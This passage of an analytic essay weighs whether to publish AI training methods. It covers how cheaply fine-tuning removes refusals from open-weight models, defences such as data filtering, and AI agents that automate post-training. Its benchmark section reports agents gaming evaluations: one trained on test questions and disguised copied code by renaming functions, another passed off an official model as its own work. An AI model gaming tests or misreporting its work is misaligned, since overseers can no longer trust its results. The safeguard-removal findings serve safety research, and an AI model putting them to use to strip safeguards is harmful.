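Nobody has real values for the numbers in that table. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency acknowledging that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes estimates of a system's effect after release as complex and dependent on context. Even experts studying the same field can leave policymakers with different impressions. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND. Both reports found that AI systems still needed a skilled human, but they looked at different kinds of system and conveyed very different levels of urgency.

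Rough estimates can be good enough when the answer is not close. In the example, the alignment recipe would have to help eight groups do serious harm, rather than one, before withholding it for two years made sense. The three-month verdict on the weights, however, reverses if the true number of groups is 17 instead of 20. Precise measurement matters most in close cases like that, where a regulator will probably have to rely on a default rule.

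The cumulative risk from successive releases is a more serious problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release adds only a little risk but together they add a great deal. Each new release also raises the baseline against which the next is judged. Özcan and colleagues make this complaint about gpt-oss, which OpenAI released after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable evaluations. The security exemption in the EU's Code of Practice uses the same moving baseline.

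Training methods may be especially prone to this. If ten papers each make training 20% more efficient, none will look alarming, but together they could make it about six times as efficient ($1.2^{10}$).

Some critics reject marginal risk assessment altogether. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of another equally careless laboratory would not make this acceptable. That is clearly right, but a proper marginal assessment would lead to the same conclusion. The second laboratory's accidents are additional, so the two together have nearly a 2% chance of causing a pandemic each month. A second copy of information that everyone already has is different because it gives a wrongdoer almost nothing new.

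A company creates problems when it treats the first kind of risk like the second. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a company that weakens its safeguards because a rival did will probably increase the total harm. One company lowering its standards could also prompt many others to do so at once.

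Supporters of the test can reasonably reply that companies or regulators should first set a level of total risk they will tolerate and then judge each addition against it, as the 2025 safety report recommends. The report adds that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to say whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Reporting both comparisons would be better still, because the first would show how far total risk had risen and the second how much difference blocking this particular release would make.

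The two figures can lead to different decisions. If the total is already too high but a new release adds almost nothing, blocking the release will not lower the total, and the government should put its effort into defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, worries that fixed baselines could make a careful developer fall behind others who use weaker safeguards. It considers the choice of baseline an open question.

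For training methods, somebody would also have to add up the gains from separate papers. A company can track its own models, but ten groups in different countries may each publish a paper that makes training 20% more efficient. Together, the ten papers would make training about six times as efficient, though each group would see only its own 20% gain.

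## How much published methods matter for removing safeguards

Once a model's weights are public, a new training recipe might help people remove the model's refusals, add dangerous knowledge, or build safeguards that are harder to remove. A new recipe adds almost nothing for removing refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning already does that. Adding knowledge takes data and skill that a recipe doesn't supply. Published methods matter most for building safeguards, where outside tests have exposed many failures and researchers have made at least one real advance.

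### Why trained refusals are shallow

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, and later safety training mainly changes which answers it gives. A model trained on thousands of virology papers keeps what it learned from them, even if it then learns to decline questions about making a virus more dangerous. Further training can undo the safety training by weakening the model's tendency to decline, without having to teach it any virology.

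*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, which it leaves largely intact. An ability that seems to be gone can therefore come back after very little retraining.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) examines how this happens inside models. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and earlier researchers had found that refusals depend on a few patterns in them. Asif and Amiri tracked these patterns in an 8B Llama model over 1,000 updates of standard fine-tuning. On harmful prompts, the match between the model's activations and its original refusal patterns fell from 0.91 to 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 7% to 41%.

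When Asif and Amiri penalised changes to the refusal patterns during training, the share of harmful requests answered rose only to 12%. This supports their causal explanation, which the correlation alone could not prove.

### How easily models lose their refusals

Asif and Amiri also measured how little fine-tuning it takes to remove safeguards. They fine-tuned five models, with 2 to 14 billion weights, on ten harmful examples each. Separately, they fine-tuned one or two models on only harmless material. They then tested every model on three standard sets of harmful requests. The table shows the lowest and highest share of requests answered across models and request sets, first after ordinary fine-tuning and then with their defence, RefusalGuard, which applies the penalty described above.

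| Fine-tuning material | Harmful requests answered | With RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples (five models) | 68–79% | 1–7% |
| Mathematics problems (two models) | 34–46% | 4–7% |
| Medical questions (one model) | 33–38% | 4–5% |
| General instructions (one model) | 35–40% | 5–6% |

The largest model did about as badly as the smaller ones, so size alone gave no protection.

The results for harmless material are more relevant to published recipes. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on medical questions could remove much of the model's safety training without meaning to or noticing. If people can remove refusals by accident, keeping a method secret won't stop those who do it on purpose. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

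RefusalGuard would help the hospital, and it lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in the medical test. But it protects a model only if the person fine-tuning the model chooses to use it, and an attacker would not. Publishing it therefore helps careful users without helping attackers.

A new recipe that halved the cost of removing safeguards would save an attacker very little. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A new recipe might matter more if existing methods always damaged the model, but they don't. When OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-120b model to stop refusing, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

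### What it takes to add dangerous abilities

That experiment was part of a larger one, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before releasing the weights. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to produce one version for biology and another for hacking.

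The biology version improved on many tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model with web browsing.

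The hacking version barely improved. Its gains on professional-level contest problems were within the margin of error, and none of the models tested completed a simulated network attack without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early, which training in hacking did little to fix. A recipe that made models better at long tasks in general might have helped an attacker more.

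OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. This is good evidence that, for one model in August 2025, even a capable attacker with a large budget would have gained only modestly from further training. It is much weaker evidence about today's stronger open models. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the "High" threshold. Their data was also limited and included no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

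METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI adopted nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. OpenAI also told METR that it had internal thresholds for "High" in biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can compare the model's scores with o3's, but they can't tell how close either model came to those thresholds.

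METR also points out that the study left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and companies that add risky abilities by accident. For example, a biology start-up might substantially retrain the model for its own research and then release the result. This gap is important because once the start-up had published its weights, anyone could use the new abilities without a recipe, data or training of their own.

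OpenAI withheld the weights of its modified models and published only an outline of how it had made them. Wallace and colleagues thought the outline would help other developers test their models more than it would help attackers. That seems right, since readers still lack OpenAI's training system and much of its data.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Fine-tuning easily recovers knowledge that a model was trained to refuse to share, because refusal training doesn't remove that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would better resist such fine-tuning if it had never learned the material. They trained several 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered out biology text that could be relevant to weapons.

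A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every flagged document, about 8% of those used in the main part of pretraining. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last part of pretraining and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted topics and scored near chance on one form of the test. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

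The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best existing post-training defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

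The experiment has several limits:

- The models were small, had no training as assistants, and were weaker than other open models of their size.
- The test used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.
- A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with a document containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence held when attackers combined supplied documents with fine-tuning.

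Filtering pretraining data also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other teams removed toxic text and got models that were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness and compliance with harmful requests don't depend on any particular fact. If so, filtering can keep knowledge of virology out of a model, but it can't make the model's refusals last or protect a charter of values like the one used for Apertus.

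The weaker result for gpt-oss is probably partly due to how little data OpenAI removed. The company cut several biology datasets by about half, and the model still did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way. The remaining data may have overlapped enough with the removed data for the model to learn most of the same material. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if nearly all of the data were removed.

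### What the extra resistance costs an attacker

An attacker who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can usually manage 10,000, so a tenfold gain in resistance would stop few attackers. Each of the long attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which costs about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. A defence that gave way after a tenth as many steps would cost about $10 to break, so filtering would add about $90 to the price of an attack if computing were the only expense.

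Data is likely to cost an attacker far more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research dataset, whose makers said they had spent over $200,000 on it and its accompanying tests, about 2,000 times the cost of the computing. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need significant help from experts. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble than the harmless substitute they used. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

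How to treat each part of a recipe depends on how much work it would save an attacker. The fine-tuning algorithm is public and saves almost none, but a well-chosen collection of dangerous documents could save months of expert work. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data as a precaution. That dataset presumably contains the documents that the filter removed, which would be a convenient starting point for anyone trying to restore the knowledge.

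### How well other defences have lasted

Most work on tamper resistance concerns post-training, because a developer can apply it to a finished model. These defences have done poorly in outside tests, and Casper and colleagues found that the ones that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer can make a model harder to misuse by making it worse at everything, so tests of a defence also have to measure what the model can still do.

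Comparing defences has been difficult because each team used its own data, measures and attack settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) presents a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, the test searches over many settings instead of using one. Defences added during alignment training largely failed under this search.

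The search helps explain why a defence can look strong in the paper that introduces it. Testing it against one version of an attack shows only that this version fails, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the settings until something works. Even the best test gives only a minimum estimate of what attackers could achieve, as O'Brien and colleagues say about their own testing.

Publishing failed experiments helps too. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the training data, expecting it to protect the model further. It gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. Other developers can avoid spending money on the same approach, or at least work out what went wrong before trying it.

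### Does publishing a defence weaken it?

Attackers may find a defence easier to defeat if they know how it works, so a developer might prefer to keep the method secret. Computer security researchers have long argued about this. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later made the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used."

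Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. Somebody can still find a hidden flaw, and designers who hide their work miss the chance to learn of it from friendly testers. The US standards agency NIST therefore chooses new encryption methods through public competitions, in which anyone can try to break the candidates before people depend on them. Openness helps only if people look for flaws and designers fix what they find.

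The argument for publishing safeguard methods is in one way stronger for open models than for ciphers, because anyone who downloads the weights has the whole defended system and can attack it in private as often as they like. They don't need to understand the defence, since ordinary fine-tuning has defeated methods designed to resist it. Keeping the recipe secret would mostly hinder outside researchers, who could test the finished model but would struggle to work out why its defence failed or how to improve it.

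But an open model has no equivalent of a cipher's key, a small secret that users can replace if it leaks. Developers also can't rely on updates to repair it. Most people who use a web browser soon install a fix, but people who want the weaker version of a model will keep it. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, because flaws in biology are also hard to fix.

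Hall and colleagues write that in most security work, a system's design is separate from the private data it handles, so designers can publish the design and protect the data, whereas an AI model's training data is part of what makes it work. Outsiders can't fully check a data filter without seeing what it removed, but releasing that material might help attackers. O'Brien and colleagues found a reasonable compromise by publishing the filter and the resulting models, so others could attack the models without having the removed documents.

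Safeguards are hard to repair after release, which is a reason to publish a defence early, before anyone depends on it. Suppose a developer plans to release a powerful model in December with a new safeguard. If it publishes the method and a small test model in June, outsiders have six months to try to break the safeguard while the powerful weights are still private. If it keeps the method secret and somebody breaks the safeguard in January, every copy of the powerful model is exposed and the developer cannot fix them. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released suit this kind of early testing because they are too weak to be very useful for harm.

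### Which parts to withhold

The table shows how publishing different things would change the position of someone who already has a model's weights.

| What someone publishes | What an attacker gains | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| An alignment recipe, such as the Apertus charter stage | Almost nothing | A method to check and improve |
| A defence such as RefusalGuard | Nothing, since they can leave it out | Protection when honest users fine-tune a model |
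| A method for filtering pretraining data | Some idea of what the model lacks | A longer-lasting safeguard for the next model |
| The documents that a filter removed | Much of the material needed to put the knowledge back | A way to check the filter, which a few vetted teams could do instead |
| The weights of a model retrained for harm | The finished ability, with no training needed | An example to study, again possible with a few vetted teams |

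Withholding alignment recipes to protect refusals would therefore hinder defenders and hardly slow attackers down. Withholding particular datasets and modified weights makes more sense. Pre-release tests should cover determined retraining as well as the removal of refusals, as OpenAI's did.

Better defences could change this advice. An unpublished attack is of little extra use to an attacker while ordinary fine-tuning can remove safeguards for a few dollars. If developers learned to build open models that withstood every known attack, a new attack that worked would be very useful. Researchers who find a software flaw usually report it privately and publish it after the developer has had time to fix it, but a fix to an open model would not reach copies already downloaded. There would be a good case for keeping that attack secret, at least until society had other protection against what the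 models could do.

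## Whether published methods let outsiders raise capabilities cheaply

The case for restricting capability recipes rests on two claims: that published methods let small groups make models much more capable, and that withholding a method stops those groups from getting the same gain another way. The first claim is largely true for narrow skills. For between $30 and a few thousand dollars, a small group can now greatly improve a model that somebody else pretrained. The second claim is weaker, because outsiders can get the same gain in several other ways, and AI agents are starting to work out recipes themselves.

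### What followed DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, and a paper on how it was made (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). In the central experiment, DeepSeek trained its pretrained V3 model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that the reasoning training cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million it had reported for V3's final training run.

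Much cheaper projects followed within days and weeks. Among the best known were TinyZero and DeepScaleR, both led from Berkeley, and s1, led from Stanford.

| Project | Starting model | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3B | Under $30 | Learned to check and revise its attempts at a number puzzle |
| s1 | Qwen2.5, 32B, already post-trained | About $20 (7 GPU-hours at $3) | AIME 2024 from 27% to 57% |
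| DeepScaleR | A 1.5B model distilled from R1 | About $4,500 | AIME 2024 from 29% to 43% |

None of these groups reproduced R1. TinyZero and DeepScaleR applied R1's kind of reinforcement learning on a small scale. The s1 team used distillation, fine-tuning a model on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Part of its gain came from making the model reason for longer at test time.

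All three also got most of their ability from the starting model. When the TinyZero group tried the same training on a model with half a billion weights, it learned only to guess. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a 7B mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Much of that Qwen model's apparent gain therefore came from bringing out habits it had already learned in pretraining. DeepSeek's own result is harder to explain this way, since its starting model was far stronger and DeepSeek trained it for much longer.

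### Ten hours, one GPU and no recipe

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work needs a human. It used AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, write code and search the web without supervision. For each run, an agent received a pretrained model, a target test, one H100 GPU and ten hours, but no training data, code or settings. There were four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven tests covering mathematics, science, code, tool use, writing and health advice, so a full evaluation had 28 runs. The tests on which official post-training adds least count most toward the overall score.

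The table shows the first results, from March 2026, alongside the public leaderboard of 5 November, which *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the November figures cover only one base model, Qwen3-4B, and leave out the tool-use test.

| March 2026, four base models | Score | November 2026, Qwen3-4B only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
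| Developers' official versions | 51.1 | Developer's official version | 61.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | GPT-6 Astra | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | Gemini 4 Argon | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 10.3 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 39.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 39.0 |
| Base model, untrained | 7.5 | Base model, untrained | 15.5 |

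The March scores are less impressive than they look, because base models often fail these tests by answering in the wrong format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised their score from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training, and Opus 4.6 scored only five points higher. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and answer in the right format, but thought further gains would be much harder.

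Agents have since closed much of the gap between the base models and their official versions. The best agent closed 36% of it in March. On a later version of the benchmark, with the same models and tests but stricter rules against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.8, closing 60% of the gap. Fable 5.1 closed 83% on the narrower November measure. It scored above the official Qwen model in writing, health advice and code, but reached only 25% on competition mathematics, compared with the official model's 53%.

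For these results, the agents trained a separate, specialized model for each test, whereas an official version has to handle every kind of task. That helps explain how an agent could take Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the tool-use test when Google's own version scored 67%. For someone who wants a single skill, a specialized model may be enough.

Rank and colleagues put GPU rental at up to $30 per run. Charges for the agents ranged from under $35 to about $910, apparently for a full set of 28 runs. Training one model with Opus 4.6 as the agent therefore cost roughly $50 in total.

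Some agents also cheated. In the later evaluations, an automated judge flagged 23 cases of agents training on test questions or on material derived from them. Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs, and in one case it hid the origin of copied code by renaming functions. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official Qwen model as its own work after its training failed. The benchmark gives such runs the base model's score, but a small group without a good judge could easily mistake a model that had only memorised the test for a capable one.

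The PostTrainBench agents were given no recipe, but they could search the web, and their pretraining had covered years of published methods. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and they used GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, following the order of steps that DeepSeek had published. PostTrainBench therefore shows what agents can do without an additional recipe, but not how they would do if the existing ones had never been published.

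### What packaged know-how adds

Other experiments come closer to measuring how much one more recipe helps, because they compare agents with and without it. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote down what experienced engineers do and gave it to agents as a set of procedures, rules and scripts. For example, the agent has to plan each round around observed failures, check its data against the real test format, do a small training run before a large one, and log every result. They ran PostTrainBench on an H20, a slower Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

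| Agent and its software | Without the package | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 |

Part of GPT-5.4's gain of nearly four points could be due to chance, since its score had a standard deviation of 2.4 across repeated runs by Rank and colleagues. But the package helped all three agents, and GPT-5.4 scored 26.2 with the same package when a partly overlapping team tested it later. The weaker agent gained twice as much, which would make sense if the package mainly prevents mistakes that a better agent avoids anyway. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the package did worse than GPT-5.4 in Codex without it.

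The value was much higher in *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which tested a more elaborate package. An agent diagnoses the model's errors, looks up several published strategies, and estimates which of them would correct those errors without damaging other skills. Each run used the equivalent of eight H20 GPUs and ended after 24 hours or three rounds of training, whichever came first. The package raised a 4B base model's scores by an average of 17.5 points across 13 tasks, while Claude Code raised them by 6.8 with the same Opus 4.8 model and computing budget. For Qwen's official post-trained version, the gains were 11.3 and 3.5 points, respectively.

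That is a large gain from know-how, although the team that designed the package also set up the agents it was compared with. When Yao and colleagues removed parts of the package one at a time, the biggest loss, 9.2 points, came from dropping the small trial runs that catch broken data and code before full training. Dropping the procedure for choosing a strategy led to a loss of 5.1 points. So a good deal of the benefit comes from ordinary engineering discipline, which no publication rule could plausibly keep secret.

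A better agent can matter more than either package. Rank and colleagues found that the top Claude score rose by 13 points as new models came out over about six months. Chen, Yang and colleagues found a larger effect in *Agent² RL-Bench* (2026). Changing only the model that drove the agent raised the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points.

### Larger budgets and repeated rounds

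A small company could spend far more than ten hours on one GPU. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten frontier models six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of credit each to turn a 30B base model from Nvidia into a general assistant. At $3 per GPU-hour, each could spend at most $3,300. All ten produced a working assistant. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra for about $2,600, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's official version across 12 tests. People who compared the two assistants' answers without knowing which had written them slightly preferred Nvidia's, but the two were rated about equal once the results were adjusted for length and formatting.

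Nvidia's model ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so these figures understate the gap to its best performance. Still, it took a few thousand dollars and no human engineers to produce a general assistant fairly close to a professional one. The amount of computing hardly mattered. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having spent about $64 and closed 41% of the gap, the same share that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash closed for about $3,100.

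A second round tested whether the gains would continue. Each agent received people's votes on its model, three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150. Eight of the ten models moved closer to Nvidia's in human ratings. The median gain across all ten was 28 points, enough to turn an even matchup into about 54 to 46. On the capability tests, the median gain was only two percentage points of the gap. This small gain may not mean that progress was levelling off, because the agents left over 40% of their computing time unused, and votes about which answer people prefer are a poor guide to improving at mathematics. One model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, which the instructions had not mentioned.

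In one run, Yao and colleagues let an agent work for 100 hours on improving a model's score on a test of instruction following. The score rose from 66.7% to 74.5% in the first day, then barely changed in the next round. The fourth attempt lowered it. The seventh, which trained the model to reason about constraints and check its own answers, raised it to 85.2%, above the 82.8% of Qwen's official version, and the eighth lowered it by two points. This is one run on one task, but the pattern is plausible. Progress stalled while the agent added more of the same kind of data and resumed when it changed its approach.

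Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied 1,338 agent runs and found that agents could reliably carry out a chosen strategy and fix broken code, but rarely reconsidered their original plan. In one run, Claude Code raised a model's score on school mathematics from 10% to 65% in four hours, then spent the rest of its time adjusting the learning rate, resampling data and training for longer. If agents still rarely reconsider their plans, a new published strategy helps them more than another description of how to run fine-tuning.

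None of these rounds made the agent itself better. Two groups took a step towards that in November 2026 by training agents on the logs of earlier training experiments. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, collected sessions from frontier models, kept 324 good ones and fine-tuned an open 35B model on them. The model's PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same setting. Zheng and colleagues used 350 logs to raise the much stronger GLM-5.3 from 36.6 to 48.2 on the November measure. Some of their logs overlapped with the coding test, but that test contributed only half a point of the gain.

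These improvements are larger than most written advice has produced, and they depend on careful selection. On a shorter version of the benchmark, Gao and colleagues' model scored 53 when they kept only sessions with both sound procedure and a successful result, and 31 or less when they applied just one of those filters. They published the data along with the code, so others can skip the collecting and sorting. But neither group used its improved agent to train that agent's successor, so nobody yet knows whether gains of this kind would compound or run out.

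### Other routes to the same gain

If DeepSeek had kept its method secret, outsiders would probably have had something similar within weeks. OpenAI had announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024 and said that it used reinforcement learning, but did not explain how. In November the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, whose recipe included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Beijing company Moonshot published a reasoning method much like DeepSeek's within days of R1's release. DeepSeek had published GRPO almost a year before R1. OpenAI's secrecy thus gave it a lead of about four months, during which rivals knew that the approach worked.

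More recent methods have had even shorter leads. SDPO and its close relative appeared a month apart, and the two projects that trained agents on experiment logs came out in the same month. Zheng and colleagues cite the other paper, so the work wasn't wholly separate, but either dataset would have taken longer to build than the time between the two papers. In all these cases someone published a second version, so they exaggerate how quickly rediscovery usually happens. They leave out any method that only one company has found and kept secret.

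Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can make the method unnecessary. When DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning recipe directly to a 32B Qwen model, the model scored 47% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning the same model on R1's outputs gave 73%. Some agents in these experiments also used distillation. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger model as a teacher in 10 of its 28 runs, mostly for writing and health advice, where there is no answer key to train against. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. In RSI Arena, Grok 4.7 downloaded Nvidia's official model, checked that the licence allowed distillation and trained on that model's answers, though not for its final submission.

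A company that wants to keep a training method's benefits to itself must therefore also protect the outputs of the model it trained. Anthropic's October safeguards are meant to do this for a hosted model, but no comparable protection is possible for a model that people have downloaded. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has, so it would not give outsiders a new method's gains before anyone had released a model trained with it.

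Closed models' lead over open ones also limits what secrecy can achieve. Alexander estimated the general lead at about six months. At training other models, the best closed agent scored 23.2 in March 2026. The open-weight Kimi K3 has since scored 32.0 under stricter rules, so open models took less than eight months to pass March's best closed score. The gap at any one time can still be wide. In November, Fable 5.1 led the best unmodified open agent by about 14 points, and Zheng and colleagues' version of GLM-5.3 reduced that gap to just over five.

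That last result is some of the better evidence for restricting a capability recipe. The GLM-5.3 weights were available to anyone, and training on a modest set of selected logs raised the model's score above those of several closed agents on this benchmark. The tested data made the difference, and assembling it took far more work than coming up with the idea of training on logs. A rule restricting the idea would have achieved little, because two groups had it at once.

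### The skill that a written recipe leaves out

A recipe may not contain everything its user needs, so keeping it secret may matter less. In the Apertus charter stage, a tokenizer mismatch spoiled the results on the 70B model. It was trivial to fix once known, but finding it required someone to suspect a configuration error when the symptom, worse mathematics, looked like a flaw in the method. Even a stage that worked at both sizes did not carry over unchanged, since Xu and colleagues built the 70B's preference data differently, adding answers generated in advance to the model's own.

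Agents have similar trouble. The base model in RSI Arena had never learned to produce the token that ends an answer, so every agent's early models kept generating text after they should have stopped. Grok 4.7 found the cause in five minutes, while others struggled with it for much of the first two days. GLM-5.3 ran 39 test jobs over seven hours trying to deal with memory errors before abandoning the standard training software and writing its own, which ran about seven times faster.

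Some of this knowledge can be written down after all. Gao and colleagues compared 100 agent sessions before and after they added explicit warnings about common mistakes:

| Problem | Sessions affected before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model fails to stop properly | 23 | 14 |
| Too little training data | 22 | 3 |
| Mostly synthetic training data | 22 | 18 |
| No final model submitted | 4 | 0 |

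The warnings nearly eliminated mistakes that an agent can avoid by following a rule, but they helped less with mistakes that it has to recognise in its own results, such as a model that doesn't stop. Fine-tuning on good sessions helped more. It raised the number of settings in which the open 35B model completed a valid training run from 15 of 28 to all 28.

The need for practical skill protected against careless use of published recipes, but that protection is weakening. For small models and standard methods, a downloadable open agent can now supply most of the graduate-level skill that Seger and colleagues thought fine-tuning needed. Nobody has tested whether such an agent would have found the Apertus fault on a 70B model.

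### If agents can devise recipes themselves

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *ImportAI 449* that within two years, AI models would be able to find an open-weight model on their own and improve it for a chosen purpose. The November results make that look conservative for narrow skills and small models. They are weaker evidence about large models or skills without a good automatic test. Dangerous skills in biology or chemistry mostly lack such a test, since checking the model's advice would require laboratory work.

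Better agents would make withholding a method less useful, because others would find it sooner. But they would also make withholding more useful, because they would let more people use a published method by filling in missing settings and fixing errors. In the invented example of the self-improvement method, withholding was better than publishing only if the method would stay undiscovered for more than six months. If agents doubled the number of groups newly able to do serious harm, from 12 to 24, and nothing else changed, that threshold would fall to less than two months. Publishing would then be the better choice only if agents also cut the time to rediscovery below the new threshold.

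The case for publishing most post-training recipes is fairly clear. An agent that can read the public literature can already use supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and withholding another variant would hinder outside researchers more than it would hinder anyone with bad intentions. A temporary delay is easier to justify when a method represents a new strategy, has greatly improved the abilities of several public models, and has no published equivalent. The same is true of large sets of selected experiment logs, which are expensive to assemble and improve any agent trained on them.

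A company that hosts a strong agent can also see what the agent is training and for whom, and can refuse to continue, a kind of control that nobody has over the use of a published paper. This control works only while hosted agents are clearly better than downloadable ones. If open agents catch up, anyone with a GPU will be able to have one develop a recipe without any provider or publication reviewer knowing that the recipe exists.

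## Whether open alignment methods help safety more than misuse

An alignment method trains a model towards whatever values its user picks, so a published one can help a government that wants a censored chatbot as well as a developer that wants a safe one. It may also make models more useful, attract investment and speed up AI development. So far, these drawbacks give little reason to withhold most alignment recipes, because the best-documented censors could probably have censored their models without published methods, and outsiders have used such methods to check and improve safety work. The case for openness is weaker when a recipe mainly raises capability, or when it would help a small state or political group that has few engineers.

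### One method, any values

The preference-training loss rewards whatever the judge rates highly, so the method doesn't depend on the tenets in the charter. A government ministry could run the Apertus charter stage with a list of official positions on Taiwan instead, and it would probably work about as well.

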